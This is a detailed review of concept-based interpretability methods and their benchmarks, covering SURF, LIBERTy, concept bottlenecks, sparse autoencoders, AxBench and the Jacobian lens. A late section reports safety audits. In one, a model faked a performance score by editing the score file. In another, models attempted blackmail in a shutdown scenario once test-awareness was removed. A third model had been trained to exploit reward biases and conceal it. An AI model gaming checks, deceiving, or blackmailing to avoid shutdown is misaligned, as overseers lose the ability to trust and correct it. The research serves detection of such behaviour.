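Suppose an explanation lists two units of stripes with an importance of 3 and one unit of grass with an importance of −1. The obvious surrogate multiplies each amount by its importance and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If the zebra logit is 5, the error is zero, and if it is 9, the error is 4. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be this simple because it represents the calculation a reader does in their head. If the reader needs another neural network to get from the concepts to the answer, they still don't know how the model reached its prediction.

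### Deletion and reconstruction

Most concept methods were introduced with their own test of faithfulness, but few of these tests fit the definition above. Many are deletion tests, which remove concepts in order of importance. To remove a concept, ACE paints its pixels grey and CRAFT sets its coefficient to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja object that removing one concept may leave traces of it or damage others, and that the altered input may be unlike anything the network normally processes. A deletion test can also make a method look more accurate than it is, because the result depends only on how the method ranks the concepts. Importance scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the same deletion curve as 600, 2 and 1, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

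The first two objections come from research on feature attribution, and Kumar and Ahuja's experiments included no deletion test. The worry about unusual inputs still applies to pixels and earlier layers, but it also matters little at the last hidden layer, where removing a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, however unusual the resulting activation is.

Two other tests rebuild an activation from the concepts and check the network's answer for it. ICE rebuilds the activation with its own vectors, and ConceptSHAP trains a small network to do it. Both tests ignore the importance scores. Swapping the importances of stripes and grass would change the logit a reader predicts from 5 to 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1, but it wouldn't change the test result, because the coefficients, 2 and 1, still rebuild the same activation. Both tests also check only the correct or predicted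 class, so an explanation can pass while getting every other class wrong.

### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the multiply-and-add surrogate for every class:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the amount of class *i*'s concept *k* in the photo and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance. The surrogate needs no training. SURF reports the average absolute error of the logits and a probability error, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's and the surrogate's class probabilities. The probability error ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the probability error is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3.

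To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The perfect one copies the network's last layer. If a class has the weights (3, 4), its only concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), with an importance of 5. For the activation (2, 1), the surrogate gives 5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 10, the same as 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. The second explanation keeps the vectors but uses random importances, and the third uses random vectors as well. A sound measure should give them progressively worse scores. The table shows the probability error for a ResNet50 retrained on Caltech-101, a dataset of photos of everyday objects and animals.

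| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test never uses the importances, so it cannot detect random ones. ConceptSHAP's test gives the random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. The extra network it trains picked the same class as the original 97.6% of the time with random concepts, compared with 9% with the perfect explanation. A network with a million parameters could in principle do well with the perfect concepts too, so the 9% probably means training went badly. (A version trained on a different loss did poorly in all three cases.) Either way, the score depends on the extra network as much as on the explanation.

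SURF ranks the three correctly, but its probability error is nearly the same for random importances as for complete randomness. Yet the surrogate with random importances still picked the network's class for 97.5% of the photos. The probability error can be large even when the classes match, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.94. Dividing them by 10 keeps the order but lowers that probability to 0.41, a probability error of 0.52.

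A perfect SURF score doesn't make an explanation informative. The explanation that gets a perfect score amounts to "this is a zebra because it lies far along the zebra direction". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with evidence that people can interpret the concepts.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same ResNet50, with five concepts per class. They included the methods described earlier, along with CDISCO, which finds its vectors with a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition, and HU-MCD, a variant of multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) that uses a segmentation model to find more recognisable concepts.

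| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

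The random explanation had a logit error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883, so CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as random vectors on these two measures. But CRAFT gave the same top class as the network for 90.6% of the photos. A reader could use its scores to tell which class the network chose, but not how much probability the network gave that class or which class came second. Even the sparse autoencoder assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes on average.

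Part of CRAFT's error comes from using its scores in a way they were not designed for. CRAFT's importance is a Sobol index, which measures a share of variance and has no sign, so multiplying it by a coefficient need not give the logit. This probably also explains why CRAFT's accuracy was only 19.6%, far worse than guessing, on a second task, in which a network decides whether a face has attributes such as glasses. Such a network normally gives a negative logit for "no", but CRAFT's coefficients and importances are never negative, so the sum of their products can't be either. MCD was the most accurate on this task, at 96.6%, compared with 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder.

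Most of the methods also learn a class's concepts only from photos of that class. SURF compares all the logits on every photo, so it applies the zebra concepts even to photos of pianos. Kumar and Ahuja give this mismatch as one of the main reasons for the large errors. It matters when the reader wants to know why the network chose "zebra" over "horse", because the horse concepts then have to give a sensible result on a zebra photo. It matters less when the reader only wants to know which parts of a zebra photo favoured "zebra", since that doesn't require the zebra concepts to work on pianos.

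Five concepts per class is fewer than the 10 that ICE normally uses or CRAFT's 25, but as the number of concepts grew, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest stopping at that point because people can hold only a few items in mind. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although a deletion test in the HU-MCD paper had shown HU-MCD to be better.

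The benchmark covers only the last hidden layer, after which the network just computes a weighted sum. This is the easiest part to explain, so poor results there count against these methods. We would learn little from good results about how the network turns pixels into the activation. SURF can't yet test earlier layers, because a linear surrogate would not match the form of the remaining computation.

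### Texts with a known cause

Another approach is to compare an explanation with the causal concept effect, which requires an altered version of each input. CEBaB, an earlier benchmark, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten by hand. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts from a causal model they wrote, so they can rerun the process with one concept changed.

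In their CV dataset, for example, gender influences education and work experience, and these influence the applicant's quality. The process has three steps:

1. Draw a value for each concept from the concepts that influence it, plus some random noise.
2. Give GPT-4o these values, an invented persona and a template based on a real text, and have it write the personal statement with its randomness switched off.
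3. To make the counterfactual, change one concept and update every concept that depends on it. Keep the noise, persona and template the same, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

The reference effect is the difference between a model's outputs on the two texts in a pair. If changing the work experience in a CV raises the model's probability of "outstanding" from 0.3 to 0.5, a faithful explanation should attribute +0.2 to that change. The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence, and posts describing symptoms, for predicting a disease. The three datasets have 3,247 pairs in total, and each text is about 300 to 350 words long.

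Toker and colleagues explained five language models with eight methods from four families. Matching finds an existing text that is similar to the original but has the other value of the concept, and compares the model's outputs on the two. Counterfactual generation has a language model edit the original text. Concept erasure removes a concept's direction from the activations. For the fourth family, they used ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV, and only for global explanations.

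The error in the table is 0 for a perfect explanation. Order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes. It is 1 for a perfect explanation and would be about 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
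| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untuned encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method therefore gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and the two worst do no better than guessing. The best method also does not use the internals of the model it explains. It was most accurate for DeBERTa, a small text classifier, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. This is probably because the matching encoder was also a small model trained for the same task, so it responded to texts much as DeBERTa did.

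Matching also did best at ranking concepts for a whole dataset. For DeBERTa's disease predictions, the three symptoms with the largest effects were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. The best matching method found all three, concept erasure found two, and ConceptSHAP found only dizziness. This is a poor result for concept vectors, though it comes from one implementation on one model and dataset.

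On CEBaB, counterfactual generation had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because CEBaB uses human edits as its reference, and a language model imitates those well. Which method does better therefore depends on how the benchmark defines a change to a concept. In the LIBERTy data, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, so the reference effect includes the model's response to those changes. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reacts to gender itself would need to hold the other concepts fixed. LIBERTy's texts are also synthetic, and its causal models are plausible simplifications that Toker and colleagues don't claim are true of the world.

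The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they had not trained on the task, react less to demographic concepts than the models they had trained, perhaps because the developers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 trained them to. This was true of race, gender and age in the CV data, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

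### Building the concepts in

Explanations of already trained networks are hard to verify, but one can instead build a network that has to use the concepts. Koh and colleagues proposed such a network, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in 2020. An encoder turns the input into a score for each named concept, and a predictor, usually linear, computes the answer from these scores alone.

Suppose a model scores a photo of a room 0.8 for "bed", 0.6 for "sofa" and 0.7 for "TV". Its predictor computes 5 × bed − sofa for "bedroom" and 2 × sofa + 2 × TV for "living room", which gives 3.4 and 2.6, so the answer is "bedroom". A user who sees that the photo contains no bed can set that score to 0. The bedroom logit then falls to −0.6 and the answer changes to "living room", without retraining. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count such corrections among the main advantages of these models in *What's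 in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on them. They add that users can tell whether a mistake came from detecting the concepts or from combining them, because the model does these in separate parts.

The explanation of the step from concepts to answer is faithful by construction, because the surrogate itself makes the prediction. But the encoder is an ordinary neural network, and the explanation is only as good as the concept scores it produces.

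A concept bottleneck usually reduces accuracy. If the answer depends on something that no concept covers, such as the size of the room, that information is lost. Adding concepts recovers accuracy but gives the reader more to inspect. According to Knab and colleagues, early bottleneck models with complete labels could match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but experts need to do a lot of work to produce such labels.

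Post hoc bottleneck models avoid both the labelling and most of the training by starting from an existing encoder. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) build one from CLIP as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations to find candidate concepts.
2. Have language models describe the images that activate each candidate most, and keep the descriptions that name visible, relevant properties.
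3. Select a set of descriptions whose text vectors together rebuild the image activations well.
4. Approximate each photo's activation by a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors and discard the remainder. The weights are the concept scores.
5. Train a linear classifier on the approximation.

This model averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 image datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's full activations. It was slightly better on ImageNet (84.48% against 83.90%) and worse on skin tumours (81.39% against 83.18%). Two earlier bottleneck models averaged 85.72% and 83.39%. The loss in accuracy has become small, at least relative to a linear classifier on the same encoder. Retraining the whole network for each task might give a more accurate baseline.

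The result is a new classifier with its own explanation, so that explanation doesn't apply to a classifier already in use. Gong and colleagues also tell the language model to give low scores to shortcuts such as backgrounds. This keeps the names of those concepts out of the list, but a weighted sum of other text vectors may still reproduce some of the same information.

### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the concept can't separate them, but the encoder could learn to score crows 0.90 and ravens 0.99. Both scores round to yes, which is correct. A predictor that computes the raven logit as 100 × score − 94.5 gets −4.5 for crows and 4.5 for ravens, so it classifies every bird correctly.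 The explanation "a raven, because it has black wings" leaves out the difference in scores that the model uses to tell the birds apart.

Leakage also undermines manual corrections. A user who sees a score of 0.90 for a crow whose wings are plainly black might raise it to 1. Although this correction is accurate, it changes the raven logit to 5.5, and the model now misclassifies the crow as a raven.

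How likely this is depends on the training:

- **Joint training** adjusts both parts together to reduce the error in the answer plus a multiple of the error in the concepts. The encoder gains from hiding useful information in the decimals.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder to the concept labels first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores. The encoder has no incentive to hide anything, but the predictor can still exploit whatever extra information the scores happen to contain.
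- **Independent training** fits the predictor to the true labels. In the example these are 1 for both birds, so the predictor can't learn the trick. This requires concept labels, and the predictor never gets used to the encoder's mistakes.

Knab and colleagues report that most models use continuous scores, even though these are more prone to leakage than yes-or-no scores. A missing concept also makes leakage more likely, as with the crows, so some researchers add unnamed concepts or a side channel that carries the remaining information around the bottleneck. This makes the named concepts less likely to leak and can recover accuracy. But the named concepts then no longer determine the answer on their own, so a user who corrects all of them may still not change it.

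A concept score can also rest on the wrong evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which bottleneck models kept predicting a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it. A person who recognises a cardinal can likewise infer that its hidden belly is red. But if a model infers "red belly" from the species, the explanation "a cardinal, because it has a red belly" is circular.

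Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, ran a similar check on concept scores for 40 retinal photos, blacking out patches and measuring how much each score changed. With scores from a general vision-language model, the correlation between how strongly the masking affected a concept and how much its score changed was 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels, depending on the dataset. For the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, it was 0.17 to 0.38. One model's scores can thus depend on the right part of the image much more for some concepts than for others. The study had no diagnostic classifier, so it doesn't show whether such scores would explain a classifier's diagnosis.

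Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage and to check what the scores are based on, but Knab and colleagues found that none has become standard. Most papers still evaluate bottleneck models by the accuracy of their answers and concepts or by the effect of corrections. The crow and raven model would have perfect accuracy on both answers and concepts.

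## What do concept vectors explain in language models?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, uses these scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. Each token has its own activation at each layer, and the model uses the same latent space for every task. A researcher can therefore look for the same "positive sentiment" vector when the model translates a restaurant review and when it answers a question about the review.

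Suppose a user asks whether "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely" is a positive review, and the model answers "positive". A token-attribution map might give "lovely" a high score and "cold" a negative one. Each map explains only one output token, so fully explaining a 50-token answer to a 200-token prompt takes 50 maps with 11,225 scores, because each new token also depends on the ones already written. A sentiment vector gives one reading per token, and the reading means the same thing in every text, so a researcher can compare readings across 10,000 reviews. But the reading doesn't show which words produced the sentiment or whether that sentiment affected the answer.

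What a concept vector can detect also depends on which token's activation a researcher reads. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal" in *Steering LLMs?*. The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, so no vector can tell the two meanings apart at that token.

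### Reading, discovering and steering

To read a concept, researchers compute its vector as they would for images, but from texts with and without the concept. They use either the difference of means or a linear classifier, usually called a linear probe. Each token has its own reading, so they must combine the readings into a score for the text. If a text's three tokens have readings of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.2, its score is 2.0 if they take the highest reading and about 0.77 if they take the average. As with images, an accurate vector shows that the layer encodes the concept or something correlated with it, but not that the model uses it.

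Researchers discover concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations from ordinary text. They then have a language model describe each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, called a feature. A fitting description shows that the activations contain a recurring pattern that people can recognise. The model may still have a concept that matches no feature, because the autoencoder may have missed it.

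To steer a model, researchers add the vector to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation, w the concept vector and α the strength. If the vector for positive sentiment is (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its reading rises from 2.0 to 5.0. If the text becomes more cheerful, the vector has a causal effect on the output, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish. TCAV also measures an effect on the output, but only that of a tiny step on one logit, whereas steering takes a large step whose effects build up over a whole text. Such a large step may produce activations that no ordinary text would, so a more cheerful output doesn't show that the model normally expresses sentiment through this vector. Testing that requires removing or replacing the concept in a text that already contains it.

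### AxBench

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open language model. They sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, so each concept should have had a matching feature. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense to make detection harder.

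The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To test steering, the model answered ordinary instructions with the vector added at various strengths. Another language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, with a score of zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

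| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
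| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one vector from the labelled texts for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. In the detection test, "prompting" means asking a language model to rate the text. In the steering test, it means putting an instruction to include the concept before the user's request.

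The high detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of the texts without it, so word choice could indicate which model wrote a text as well as whether it contained the concept.

The sparse autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the training texts instead of its published description, so much of its poor result came from the descriptions rather than the dictionary. Better selection did not improve steering, though. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Pahde and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and steering with images.

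Integrated gradients did worse than guessing at detecting concepts, but this did not test the method in its usual use. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, attributed the classifier's output to the tokens, and used the token scores to detect the concept. Prompting steered the models better than the other methods did, but this is also little evidence about explanation. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers train such models to follow instructions, and a successful prompt does not show how the activations represent a concept.

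### Supervised labels for features

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels for sparse autoencoder features would improve steering. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the share of tokens on which each feature was active. They then matched the features to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". A good match had to be active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches.

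With these features, the autoencoder steered almost as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say the benchmark used a single value.

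The comparison also favours the autoencoder because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only features that already matched a tag well and seemed likely to affect the output, whereas in AxBench a method must steer towards a given concept. Their result is good evidence that some features are effective and that poor labels had hidden this, but it doesn't show that users will find a feature for the particular concept they want.

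### A probe against a dictionary

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts in which the user intends harm. They expected a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features to ignore superficial patterns and so handle unfamiliar prompts better. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some of which were disguised in ways not found in the training data.

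A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on the same scale as AxBench's detection score. The autoencoder's best single feature could not even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap.

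Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the features may represent misleading patterns just as well as the relevant ones. Their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

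The autoencoder did help expose flaws in the data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the scores understate what the autoencoder contributed. The team still decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing its own result and negative findings from other groups.

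*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by one of those groups, found no consistent improvement from adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods. The group could also detect misleading patterns and poor data with simpler tools. One such tool, according to Smith and colleagues, was reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers describe a pattern of early gains for autoencoders disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

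### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that the negative results come from tasks where someone has already named the concept. Probes are trained on labelled examples, which gives them an obvious advantage when such examples exist. In discovery, nobody can label examples beforehand because the concept is not yet known. An auditor might be looking for an unknown property that biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher for one that predicts an illness.

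This account fits AxBench and the harmful-intent test, which both specified the concept in advance. But finding a misleading pattern in a dataset is a discovery task, and the simpler tools did about as well as autoencoders at it. A probe trained to separate two datasets can lead a researcher to the question marks without anyone naming them first. The case for autoencoders is stronger when there are no labelled groups to compare.

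In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations. A dictionary this incomplete can still reveal something useful and unexpected, but if an auditor searches it for a suspected bias and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the bias is absent.

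### Vectors for words a model might write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use the Jacobian lens, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary and needs neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary. Across 1,000 texts, they measured how a small change in a layer's activation at one position alters the final layer's activation there and at later positions. They averaged these rates of change into a matrix J, so that effects peculiar to one text mostly cancel. The lens's vectors are the rows of WJ, where W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into logits.

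The vector for "Spanish" is the direction that, on average, most raises the logit for "Spanish" now or later in the text. A researcher can read all the vectors at once and list the words with the highest scores. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words.

To test whether a model uses a concept, the researchers swapped two of these vectors. They measured how much of each the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally continues with "8", and the list at the middle layers includes "spider". When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet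 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

This is stronger evidence than steering with a concept the researcher chose, because the swap replaces something already present in the activation and the new answer follows from the replacement. Swaps failed more often in another test, which used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. There, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, mostly where the original word had a high reading before the swap.

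The researchers also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
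| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers that required naming the language or reasoning from it changed almost every time, while the continuation and the detection of a switch hardly changed. The language's name appeared in readings of the activations about equally often in all the tasks. A model can therefore encode a concept during every task but use that representation for only some of them. Although "Spanish" can be read in the activations, this vector does not explain the Spanish continuation, which presumably relies on some other representation of the language.

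Gurnee and colleagues also tested difference-of-means vectors, which they computed by taking the model's activation when asked about a concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part built from 16 of the lens's word vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But when they asked the model to think of an item and name it, swapping that part alone moved the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. Most of a concept vector may therefore have little to do with a particular behaviour, even when the whole vector detects the concept well.

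The paper interprets these results as evidence for something like a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The experiments measured the effects of swapping and removing vectors, so the comparison with consciousness is a further inference. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assess it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels, but say the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts "remains to be fully demonstrated". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes no firm view on the comparison, but accepts that models store intermediate results in this way. He reports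 reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

### How a laboratory examines its own models

Anthropic has applied the lens to transcripts from its safety tests. In one from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" ranked high in the readings while the model typed the false values. In another exchange, previously discussed in the Opus 4.5 system card, someone gave the model invented search results. The readings included "fake" and "injection", although the reply never mentioned the results. The researchers measured the rank of these words and inferred from them that the model intended to deceive in the first case and recognised a trick in the second. A few chosen transcripts can't show how often such readings mislead.

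The researchers tested one interpretation by changing the model's activations. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readings included "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. This is plausible, but the main comparison was with the unaltered model, so disturbing the activations in general could have caused some of the change. The model still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

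A training experiment with Haiku 4.5 included a better control. The researchers trained the model to write reflections about honesty when someone interrupted its work. It then became more honest about invented software bugs even without interruptions, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so general damage from the removal is unlikely to explain the increase. The effect was less specific on a second test of deceptive role-play, where the same kind of removal made both models worse.

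Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by using a model with a deliberately implanted flaw. Gurnee and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. On ordinary requests, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for this model but never for a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older technique, which applies W directly to the activation without J, found neither word. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick these two words out of a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

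Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and expects it to give many false positives and miss some important things. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass these vectors, as the Spanish continuation did. Swapping or removing the vectors would then not change the misbehaviour.

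## Do people understand a network better through concepts?

Suppose a network recognises zebras mainly by the grass around them, and an explanation names "grass" as the most important concept. Researchers can test what a person gets from this explanation by asking them to predict the network's answer for a zebra on a road, say whether the network has a flaw, describe what a set of highlighted patches has in common, or rate the explanation.

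These tests can disagree. Someone may recognise grass at a glance and still wrongly predict the network's answer for the zebra on the road, because the explanation doesn't show whether stripes alone would be enough. Even people who predict correctly may prefer an explanation about stripes, because that is how people recognise zebras.

### Captions and pictures

Kim and colleagues used their captioned photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to test both TCAV and how people read saliency maps. They trained one network on photos whose captions always named the right class. For three others, they replaced a growing share of the captions with random words such as "rabbit", up to 100%.

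All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, judging by their accuracy on photos without captions. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of random captions in the training data, which makes sense because a network gains more from using the picture when the captions are unreliable.

The researchers then computed one concept vector from photos of each class and another from captions with the rest of the image scrambled. The TCAV scores followed the accuracies. The picture concept had a high score for cabs in all the networks, and its score for cucumbers rose with the share of random captions. This is good evidence for TCAV when there are two candidate concepts, both known in advance. But the test without captions is only an approximate standard, because a network that can do without the caption may still have relied on it more than on the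 picture when both were present.

In the second half of the experiment, 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at saliency maps for the networks with 0% and 100% random captions. Some maps were made with integrated gradients and others with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a photo. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, they saw four photos with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence.

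The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference between the cues or picked the wrong one. For cabs, workers who judged the network trained on correct captions thought the caption mattered more, while those who judged the network trained on random captions saw no clear difference, although that network could have learned nothing useful from the captions. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led them to the right cue, the other did not.

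In a 2022 book chapter, Yeh and colleagues write that TCAV did better than saliency maps in this experiment, and that users given TCAV scores could "almost always" tell which cue the network used. Kim is a co-author of the chapter, but the original paper reports no group of workers who saw TCAV scores. It compares the workers' answers about saliency maps with the TCAV scores. The chapter also misreports 52% of answers as 52% of users, and it describes one network as depending on the text and the other on the object, whereas in the original both networks relied on the picture to classify cabs. Unless the researchers tested another group and never published the result, the claim about TCAV users is a mistake.

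Workers shown TCAV scores instead of saliency maps would probably have done well, but that would prove little, because they would only have to see whether the bar for "picture" or the bar for "caption" is longer. One could make a similar chart from a saliency map by adding up the scores inside and outside the caption. The experiment shows that people struggle to get this answer from heatmaps, but not whether concepts would help more than any other summary that names the two candidates.

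### Predicting a network's answers from heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photos. For each photo, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for the examples. Nobody saw the new photo's heatmap, which could have revealed the network's answer.

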